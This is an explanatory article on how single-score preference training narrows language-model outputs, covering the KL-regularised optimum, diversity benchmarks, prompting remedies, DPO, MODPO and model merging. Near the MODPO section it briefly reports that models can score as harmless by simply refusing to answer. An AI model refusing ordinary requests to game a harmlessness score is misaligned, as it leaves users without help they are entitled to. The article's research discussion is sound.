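# Training AI systems for diversity and plural values instead of a single score

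## What training on a single score does to a range of good answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and developers adjust those probabilities in several rounds of training. In the later rounds, a scoring system usually gives each response a single score, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. This has made chat assistants more useful and models more accurate at mathematics. It also tends to narrow the range of answers a model produces, because an answer that scores slightly below the best can lose nearly all its probability, even if many people would have been happy with it.

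Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few responses although others are as good or nearly as good. Some try to prevent it by changing the score so that it rewards difference, or by changing the distribution that training aims at. Others use several objectives or several groups of people instead of a single score. Much of this work starts from the same standard objective, which has an exact solution, so one can calculate before training what will happen to a good second-best answer.

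### The usual objective

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and can be treated here as a probability distribution over responses. In mathematics and programming, a checking program often replaces the reward model and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

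A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert points out, and a policy can over-optimise a proxy. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the same language model as it stood before this stage. The objective is then to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score r(y) of responses y drawn from the policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

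Practitioners tend to choose a small β. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports using 0.01 for generating images from text and 0.02 for editing images, because editing is more prone to collapse. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty.

A widely used algorithm for pursuing this objective is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works in three steps:

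1. Sample a group of responses to the same prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, with β at 0.04) and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
3. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, while the KL penalty pulls back towards the reference model.

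So GRPO compares a response only with its siblings in the group. A good answer in a very good group has a negative advantage.

### The best possible policy

Suppose training succeeds perfectly. The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of a single response, with a multiplier λ to keep the total at one, and set the result to zero:

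r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the formula. Physicists have long known this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently. Lambert calls it a "reward-tilted reference" and warns that the result holds only when the penalty is applied.

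The constant Z is hopeless to compute for real text, because it sums over every possible response. Luckily one can do without it. Write the formula for two answers, divide one by the other, and Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio, which is worth trying on a few cases.

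If two answers have equal scores, the exponential equals 1 and only the reference model's ratio remains. An answer that was nine times as common as the other before training is still nine times as common afterwards. Equal scores are normal in mathematics, where every correct solution scores 1. Lowering β takes probability away from wrong answers but doesn't change the relative shares of correct ones, so an unusual correct solution stays unusual however long training runs.

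If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a small gap in their scores becomes a very large ratio between their probabilities. A gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. Some of the gaps between good answers will be errors of the reward model, and the exponential magnifies those as much as real differences in quality.

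When two answers differ in both score and starting probability, β determines which one ends up more likely after training. If a common answer starts nine times as likely as a rare one, but the rare one scores 0.1 higher, they end up equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. Below that value the rare answer is more likely, and above it the common one is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two high-scoring regions, one scoring 0.75 and the other 1.0. The formula predicted that the more likely region would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the trained policy it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Only one value of β makes a given pair of such answers equally likely, and that value may differ for other pairs.

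### Four metaphors about time

In a made-up example, the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time" and there are only four possible responses. One compares time to a river and scores 0.90. Another makes the same comparison in other words and scores 0.88. A third compares time to a weaver and scores 0.80, and the fourth is nonsense and scores 0.20. The example uses a river because *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) found that three commercial models defaulted to river metaphors when given almost this prompt.

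Let the reference model start with 25% on each response. The optimal policy then looks like this:

| Response | Score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.90 | 33.0% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 88.1% |
| River, reworded | 0.88 | 31.7% | 37.4% | 37.1% | 11.9% |
| Weaver | 0.80 | 27.1% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 0.004% |
| Nonsense | 0.20 | 8.1% | 0.04% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

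At β = 0.05, the two rivers together have 92.5% of the probability and the weaver has 7.5%. At β = 0.01, the weaver almost disappears, even though its score of 0.80 is not low. With no penalty, the best policy writes the first river every time.

A larger β can help, and 0.1 looks like a decent compromise in this table, but only because the nonsense scores far below the other answers. If it had been a plausible but poor metaphor scoring 0.70, it would have kept a noticeable share of the probability too. GX-Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulation. A stronger penalty covered the good answers better, though still imperfectly, and left more probability on bad ones.

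The table counts paraphrases as separate responses because the KL penalty compares the probabilities of strings of words. This unfairly favors ideas that appear in many wordings. The river idea began with 50% because it appeared in two. With a hundred wordings in the reference model, it would have begun with far more, and the penalty would have protected that advantage as part of the reference distribution.

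GRPO also ends up making the weaver less likely, but in a slightly different way. In a group that contains each of the four responses once, the average score is 0.695. The weaver scores above that, so its probability rises. Once the nonsense has disappeared, a typical group contains only good answers. If it contains one of each, the average is 0.86, and the weaver, whose score hasn't changed, is 0.06 below it. GRPO divides this small shortfall by the group's standard deviation, which is now only 0.043, giving the weaver an advantage of about −1.4. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave out this division for a related reason, which is that it amplifies noise in finely graded scores.

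### A non-zero probability is not variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw a more comforting conclusion from the same formula. They prove that if the reference model gives every option some probability (a property called full support), the optimal policy does too. They conclude from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

The theorem is correct, since an exponential is never zero. But the conclusion only follows if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero, and no user would mean that. At β = 0.01, the weaver and the nonsense answer both have nonzero probability, but someone would have to send the prompt about 25,000 times to expect to see the weaver once. Juneja and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring options as the penalty weakens.

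Penalising the "forward" KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), protects rare answers better than the usual KL penalty, but it can still leave 95% or more of the probability on one strategy. The forward penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for anything the reference model covers approaches zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates that the total probability left for everything except the best strategy is at most β times the reference model's share for those other strategies, divided by the gap in score. If two strategies start with equal probability, with a score gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the weaker one keeps at most 5%, compared with 0.0045% under the usual penalty.

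*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines right-or-wrong scoring, where the optimum depends on the KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that uses them all, so the objective gives no reason to prefer variety. With a small penalty, the optimum is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. That target is close to ideal, because it keeps the reference model's ratios among correct answers.

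Dymetman argues that a real network usually cannot represent that target exactly and can only approximate it. His toy case has five outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers just as the filtered reference model does. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With his figures, the repetitive policy scores higher on the usual objective whenever β is below roughly 0.064, because the five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing the spread. A language model has far more than five possible outputs, but the mechanism requires only a small β and an imperfect fit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward term itself, which the KL term only opposes.

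### Three things that "diversity" may mean

So far, "variety" has meant the number of different ideas one model produces when given the same prompt many times. The word has two other uses in this field, and a method that helps with one kind of variety may not help with the other two.

Diversity may also refer to several objectives. The river's score of 0.90 could combine separate judgements of clarity and originality. Suppose the river earns 1.0 for clarity and 0.5 for originality, the weaver earns 0.75 and 1.0, and the developer weights clarity at 0.8 and originality at 0.2. The totals are then 0.90 and 0.80, as before. Any rule that turns several values into one number is called a scalarisation. With equal weights, the weaver would score higher, 0.875 to 0.75. Neither metaphor is better on both objectives, so both belong to the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is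 better on one objective without being worse on another. The reworded river, at 0.975 and 0.5, falls outside it because the original is clearer and just as original. Keeping track of several objectives does not by itself produce varied outputs, because a weighted sum is still one number. The ratio formula applies to it unchanged, and the policy may settle on a single well-balanced metaphor.

Finally, diversity may concern differences in people's values. Suppose half the readers would give the weaver 1.0 and the other half 0.6, while everyone gives the river 0.90. The weaver's average is 0.80, below the river's, so training on the average drives out an answer that half the readers liked best. Varying the outputs does not generally fix this, since a model can answer a disputed political question in ten different styles and take the same side each time. A single careful response that lays out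 both positions may serve both groups, even if every sample is the same.

### When one answer is wanted

Giving the same answer every time is a fault only where people want variation. Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight categories by what would count as a meaningful difference between answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so a model that varied its answer would sometimes be wrong. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and always getting the same one is a small loss. Rolling an imaginary die requires variation, while a question about the number of divisors of 196 allows different methods but only one result. For questions about history, different factual perspectives can be useful, but Jain and colleagues warn that a crude push for variety could misrepresent what happened.

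For problems with one correct result, concentrating the model's answers is much of what the developer wants from training. *DeepSeekMath* compared several solutions per problem from its model before and after GRPO. Training helped when the most frequent answer counted, but brought no gain when it was enough for any one of the solutions to be right. The paper interprets this as reinforcement learning making correct answers already within the model's reach more likely to come out on top, without adding to its fundamental abilities. That helps a student who wants the answer once, but a researcher who can check a hundred attempts and needs only one to succeed may gain nothing. Dymetman cites later studies in which such a user would have done better with the base model.

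Whether two responses count as different therefore depends on the task, and general-purpose measures capture this only roughly. Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. A simple measure of vocabulary differences correlated with the majority's labels at roughly 0.65. Language-model judges reached 0.90 or more when their instructions specified what counts as a difference for that kind of prompt. The study is small, and agreement was weakest on creative writing, where the annotators also disagreed most about what counts as a difference.

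## Infinity-Chat and the measurement of sameness in language models

The calculations so far describe an ideal policy with a handful of possible answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same narrowing in more than 70 real language models. They found that a model asked the same open question fifty times tends to give similar answers, and that answers from different companies' models are also similar. Later studies have reused their method, and one from September 2026 disputes how much can be concluded from the resulting numbers.

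### The questions

Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind these findings, comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues kept 37,426 short English requests and used GPT-4o to separate those with many good answers from those with one. This gave them 26,070 open-ended queries, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Give me a tip for managing a team of coworkers". Another 8,817 were closed, like a question about the number of atoms in 6.71 grams of sulfur.

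Infinity-Chat's taxonomy has 6 broad categories and 17 narrower ones, drafted by hand from about 100 queries. GPT-4o then applied it to the rest. A query can carry several labels. Creative writing covers 58.0% of the queries, explanations of concepts 23.6% and brainstorming 15.2%. Controversial questions make up only 2.5%, and questions about values 2.3%, so Infinity-Chat mostly tests whether models produce more than one idea and is a poor test of whether they represent more than one set of values. The shares are approximate, since human annotators agreed with 74.7% of the automatic labels.

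### Fifty answers to one question

For 100 of the queries, each model wrote 50 responses. That is far too much text for people to compare, so Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), which adopts the same measure, writes the average over all pairs of N responses as

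mean similarity = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)/(‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖), summed over all i ≠ j

Subtract this from 1 and you have the mean embedding distance, which is zero when all the responses are identical.

For the 25 models that *Artificial Hivemind* covers in most detail, mean similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-query pairs. Across all models the share was about 70%, because the smallest models' answers vary more. Alibaba's tiny Qwen2-0.5B exceeded 0.8 on 20 of the 100 queries, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on 88.

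Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o's responses had a similarity of 0.88 to one another, 0.81 to DeepSeek-V3's and 0.75 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 therefore gives only slightly more variety than asking GPT-4o again. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

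Users who want more variety can raise the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities for the next word. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 2 unlikely words come up much more often. The results above use a temperature of 1.0 and a filter that removes the least likely words. Jiang and colleagues also tried 2.0 with min-p sampling, a filter that adjusts its cut-off to the model's confidence. Extreme repetition became rarer, but 61.2% of comparisons still exceeded a similarity of 0.8, and 81% exceeded 0.7.

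It's hard to say how large an improvement this is, because the paper describes the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, while the 79% is a share of whole cases. The temperature and the filter also changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

### The same idea, or only the same topic?

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired random responses to different queries and got similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this baseline is too easy to exceed. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen have almost nothing in common, whereas any two sensible metaphors about time share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length.

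They therefore measured pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses into ideas, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Infinity-Chat's same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after this correction. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on the 61.2% figure, and it is unclear what that figure counts. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

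Jiang and colleagues described the time metaphors as two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked this claim, by having a language model read 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models and note what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, with many other comparisons in small numbers. The second cluster therefore nearly disappears, but the responses are still heavily concentrated on rivers. Time was also a favourable example for showing sameness, because it had the greatest similarity within models of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and the Internet.

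Neither group knows how similar human answers would be. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that overuses it may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses from online workers, but they dropped the comparison because they suspected that a language model had written most of the responses.

Newer models don't seem to have improved. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

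### Counting ideas

Embeddings reflect wording and topic as well as ideas. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) try to count the ideas directly. They treat two responses as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. For example, a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as new.

They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100. To sort a batch, a program compares each new response with a random member of every existing group. It puts the response in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The groups are called semantic classes, and the score is the number of classes among k responses.

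With ten responses per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Smaller models did better. Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, averaged 6.74, compared with 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Some of the extra variety came from poor responses, so Zhang and colleagues also report a score that includes quality. A response's quality rating, from 1 to 10, counts only if the response starts a new class. Each position has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, since the user may have stopped reading. Ten copies of an answer rated 8 would score 1.8, and ten different answers rated 8 would score 8. Llama-3.2-1B scores 2.81 and its largest relative 3.39, reversing their order. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, the 2-billion-parameter version scores higher than the 27-billion one, at 4.63 to 3.77.

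*NoveltyBench* also includes a small human comparison. Eight of the project's researchers, all from one institution, answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. This compares several people with one model asked repeatedly, which is relevant if the model would replace a group of people. It doesn't show whether one person asked ten times would give more varied answers than a model.

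Unlike a class count, the Vendi score takes into account how common each class is. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of n responses. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which can be read as an effective number of different answers. For ten answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 10 if they are all completely different.

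Here are the measures applied to four made-up batches of ten time metaphors. The embedding similarity is assumed to be 0.9 between two wordings of the same idea and 0.7 between different ideas, which is close to the level Schaeffer and colleagues found.

| Ten answers | Semantic classes | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, from classes | Vendi score, from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One river sentence, ten times | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
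| The river in ten wordings | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Seven rivers, two weavers, one thief | 3 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ten different comparisons | 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 3.2 |

The class count is 3 for the third batch, and would also be 3 for a more even split of four, three and three. A Vendi score computed from the classes is 2.2 for the third batch and 3.0 for the more even split, but any classification errors affect the score. Mean embedding distance increases when responses are only reworded, and because it is an average, it can't distinguish a batch with one outlier from a batch of mild variations.

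The last column matters most when reading papers. In it, ten different ideas score only 3.2, because answers to the same question never have zero similarity in an embedding. A Vendi score therefore means little unless the reader knows which similarity measure was used to compute it. All of these measures except Zhang and colleagues' combined score would also give high scores to ten unrelated pieces of nonsense.

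For mathematics and programming, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, one model might always solve the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each of them 40% of the time. On a single attempt, the first model averages 50% and the second 40%. With five attempts, the first model still averages 50%, but the second averages 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Pass@k therefore shows how much a model loses by putting all its probability on a wrong answer.

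This metric doesn't measure variety, because ten copies of one correct proof score the same as ten different correct proofs. It also gives guessing too much credit when there are only a few possible answers, and it requires a way to check correctness, which nobody has for metaphors.

### Scores for answers that people disagree about

How well training on a single score works depends on the quality of the scores. To test them, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements on Infinity-Chat, with 25 people judging each item. The judgements comprise 18,750 ratings of single responses from 1 to 5, covering 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, and 12,500 choices between two responses to the same prompt. Most preference datasets have only a few annotators per item, too few to tell a mediocre answer from one that half the readers love and half dislike.

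The Infinity-Chat study compared average human ratings with scores from 6 reward models, 4 language models acting as judges, and 56 language models where each model's score was the probability it assigned to the response. All three kinds of score agreed less with the human ratings on responses that divided the annotators, and also on responses of similar quality. For example, the correlation between the human ratings and Qwen2.5-72B's probabilities was 0.38 over all 750 responses and 0.15 over the 123 most disputed.

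Part of this drop probably comes from how the subsets were chosen. Keeping only responses with similar average ratings leaves less variation to predict, which lowers even a good scorer's correlation. Disputed responses have a milder version of this problem because their averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models handle disagreement especially badly.

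But the practical worry doesn't depend on that comparison. When people like two answers equally well on average, a reward model will still usually score one slightly higher, and training with a small β makes the language model produce that answer almost every time. Even a reward model that predicted the average perfectly would give a divisive answer and a bland one the same score if their average ratings were equal.

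### Which stage of training loses the variety

Language models could lose variety during pretraining on a large body of text, supervised tuning on example answers, or preference training with RLHF or a related method. The Infinity-Chat results can't establish where this happens, because Jiang and colleagues tested finished chat models and left models without instruction tuning for future work.

Preference training has long been the main suspected cause of sameness in language models' output. Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning in models that summarise text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirk's team found reinforcement learning reduced variety in both wording and content.

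Shypula and colleagues compared versions of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models from each stage of training. The preference-tuned models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning, often showed less variety than the earlier versions on measures that don't account for quality.

Supervised tuning can narrow a model just as sharply if its examples all favour the same kind of answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment using everyday dilemmas that divide people along cultural lines, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each dilemma offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new dilemmas, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

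After supervised tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions. Preference training moved Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the same way. The shift carried over to answers in the models' own words, although training had used only multiple choice.

This suggests that the algorithm matters less than how one-sided its training data is. But the experiment is deliberately extreme. Commercial training mixes many aims and annotators, so Dierking and colleagues can't say how much each stage contributes in a product like ChatGPT.

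A model already favors some answers before it is tuned. Pretraining teaches it how often people write each thing, and people often write about time as a river. Among equally good answers, the KL penalty preserves that imbalance. Low variety in a finished model may therefore come from a combination of human habits learned in pretraining, narrow examples in supervised tuning, and further concentration in preference training. No study covered here measures all three contributions in the same model.

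### Variety among good answers

A base model produces a lot of unwanted variety. It may wander off topic or write programs that don't run. Shypula and colleagues argue for counting only the differences among acceptable outputs, and when they do, they find that preference-tuned models are more diverse than base models and supervised fine-tuned ones.

The main test uses 108 open-ended programming tasks adapted from competition problems. Each task keeps only the problem's description of the input, so a model can write any function that accepts it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the tests, however different their code looks. The simplest form of the score is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by the number of attempts.

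Shypula and colleagues report that, for code, preference tuning made the valid programs less varied as a group, but produced so many more of them that the total number of different behaviours still rose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a base model makes 100 attempts, of which 20 run, with 15 different behaviours between them. It scores 0.15, the number of different behaviours divided by the number of attempts. A preference-tuned model also makes 100 attempts, of which 80 run, with 40 different behaviours, so it scores 0.40. Its score is higher even though only half of its running programs add a new behaviour, compared with three quarters of the base model's.

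They found a similar advantage on 100 story prompts, where a language model judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity.

This is a serious correction to the claim that preference training simply destroys variety. How far this correction applies depends on who discards the bad outputs. Someone generating training data can sample a thousand programs and discard the broken ones, so they need many different valid programs per attempt. A person who asks a chat assistant for one story never sees the base model's failures. For a thousand such people, the relevant measure is how much their acceptable stories differ from one another, and preference-tuned models did worse on that measure, at least for code.

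The threshold for programs is also low, since a function that runs but does something pointless still counts. A second version of the score, which averages over pairs of programs, oddly treats a valid program and a broken one as different. A model whose 100 programs all behave identically would score 0, but if half of them crashed, it would score about 0.5.

### Familiar text, and what a prompt can recover

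Preference training magnifies small gaps in score, and Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason why those gaps favor typical answers. People tend to prefer familiar text, so they rate a typical answer slightly higher than an unusual one of equal merit, and the reward model learns this preference.

The effect is easy to work out. Let the reward model add a bonus α · log π_ref(y) for familiarity, on top of the answer's true merit r(y). Put the sum into the formula for the best policy, and it becomes

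π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a river metaphor that was nine times as common as an equally good weaver metaphor becomes 81 times as common instead of staying at nine. A smaller β widens the gap further, so a preference too weak to notice in any single rating can have a large effect on the trained model.

Verbalized sampling works around the problem with a prompt. The user asks the model for several answers, each with an estimate of its probability, and picks from the list. A model asked for one metaphor most typically replies with a river, but its typical reply to a request for five contains five different comparisons.

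Some of Schaeffer and colleagues' data fits this idea, though they collected it for another purpose. They asked each of 15 models 50 times for one metaphor about time, and 132 of the 750 responses listed several. Of the 37 different comparisons across all responses, 26 appeared only in those lists. At least some of the models could produce the alternatives but rarely or never gave them as a single answer.

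Other prompts recover less diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings across twelve topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and another that asked it to avoid what most language models would say. The responses spread out in the embedding space. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance, and nobody checked the quality of the metaphors. Paraphrasing the question also does little. In Jiang and colleagues' test with 42 models, responses to the same wording had a similarity of 0.82, and responses to a paraphrase had a similarity of 0.78.

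Zhang and colleagues had more success by giving the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one. This works for a user who wants ten ideas in one sitting. For ten users who each ask once to get different answers, the company behind the assistant would have to build the variation into the product, for instance by rewriting prompts before they reach the model.

Prompting also works only if the model can still follow the prompt. Dierking and colleagues told their one-sided models which side to argue for. Early in training the models could argue either side, but later they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction said. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognise which of the two answers matched the requested view, so outright refusal explains only a small share of them. After a short round of further training on questions about which answer expresses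 which view, Llama 3.1 went from following almost no such instructions to following over 90%, though its default answers stayed largely as one-sided as before.

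## MODPO: several objectives combined by weights

A prompt can only bring out answers the model can still give, so other researchers change the training. One approach is to train a family of models, each with its own balance of objectives, and let users choose between them. In the earlier example, the river metaphor won when clarity had a weight of 0.8, and the weaver won when clarity and originality had equal weight. A developer could offer both by training one model at each setting.

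Doing this with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because each new balance of objectives needs another full training run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which needs less compute. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which handles a single objective.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

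DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, where someone has preferred one response, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The chance is 50% with no gap and 73% with a gap of 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also commonly uses to fit a reward model to people's choices.

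DPO skips the reward model by running the formula for the best policy backwards, a derivation that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. If π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), then

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The awkward constant Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is β·d, where

d = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))

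The value d measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response, compared with the reference model. DPO minimises −log σ(β·d), averaged over the pairs. This is an ordinary classification loss, and the policy doesn't need to generate text during training. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the method performs as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning.

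DPO is simpler than RLHF but has the same optimum, so it also tends to concentrate probability on the preferred answer. Suppose 73% of people prefer one of two answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model will then almost never write the other answer, even though more than a quarter of people preferred it.

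### Adding a second objective

MODPO puts a weighted sum in place of the single reward. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the policy should maximise

E[w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Let r₁ be helpfulness and r₂ be concision. The preference pairs record only which response people found more helpful. A reward model trained beforehand on concision is used to compute the margin, m = r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻), which is how much more concise the preferred response is.

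The derivation follows DPO's. Running the best-policy formula backwards now gives the weighted sum of the two rewards instead of a single reward. Solve for r₁, take the gap between the two responses, and Z cancels again:

r₁(y⁺) − r₁(y⁻) = (1/w) · (β·d − (1 − w)·m)

The right-hand side is MODPO's logit, and the loss is −log σ of that logit. At w = 1 the margin is zero and the loss is the same as ordinary DPO's. At w = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so a developer who wants only the second objective has to train on it separately.

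Despite the minus sign, the formula doesn't penalize a response for being concise. Rearranging it shows that training pushes β·d towards w times the gap in helpfulness plus (1 − w) times m, so a positive margin raises the preferred response's probability.

For example, suppose 73% of people find a detailed answer more helpful than a short one, the detailed answer scores 2 points lower on concision, and β is 0.1. At w = 0.9, the detailed answer's odds against the short one are about 1,100 times higher than in the reference model. At w = 0.7 they rise by a factor of only 2.7, and at w = 0.5 they fall by a factor of about 150. The odds match the reference model's at w = 2/3, and small changes in weight near that point switch the model from mostly detailed answers to mostly short ones.

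MODPO trains a separate model for each weight, though all of them can share one reward model for the second objective. Zhou and colleagues needed 4.0 hours of GPU time per model to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum. For long answers to factual questions, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. In a test that used existing reward models in place of human judges, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, though reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to answer, a strategy that is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. All their evaluators were automatic.

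### Merging models instead of training more

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid training a model for every weight. They train one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the models' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a network does. For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is

θ = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂

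A user can choose λ after training, and each new value costs only an average.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical finding called linear mode connectivity. On every reward, an equal merge of two models should score at least the average of their scores. If the models score 8 and 4 for completeness, for example, the merged model should score at least 6. The researchers found this across their tasks when the models shared a pretrained starting point, probably because fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters far. It fails for networks trained from scratch, and there is no full theoretical guarantee of it even for models that share a starting point.

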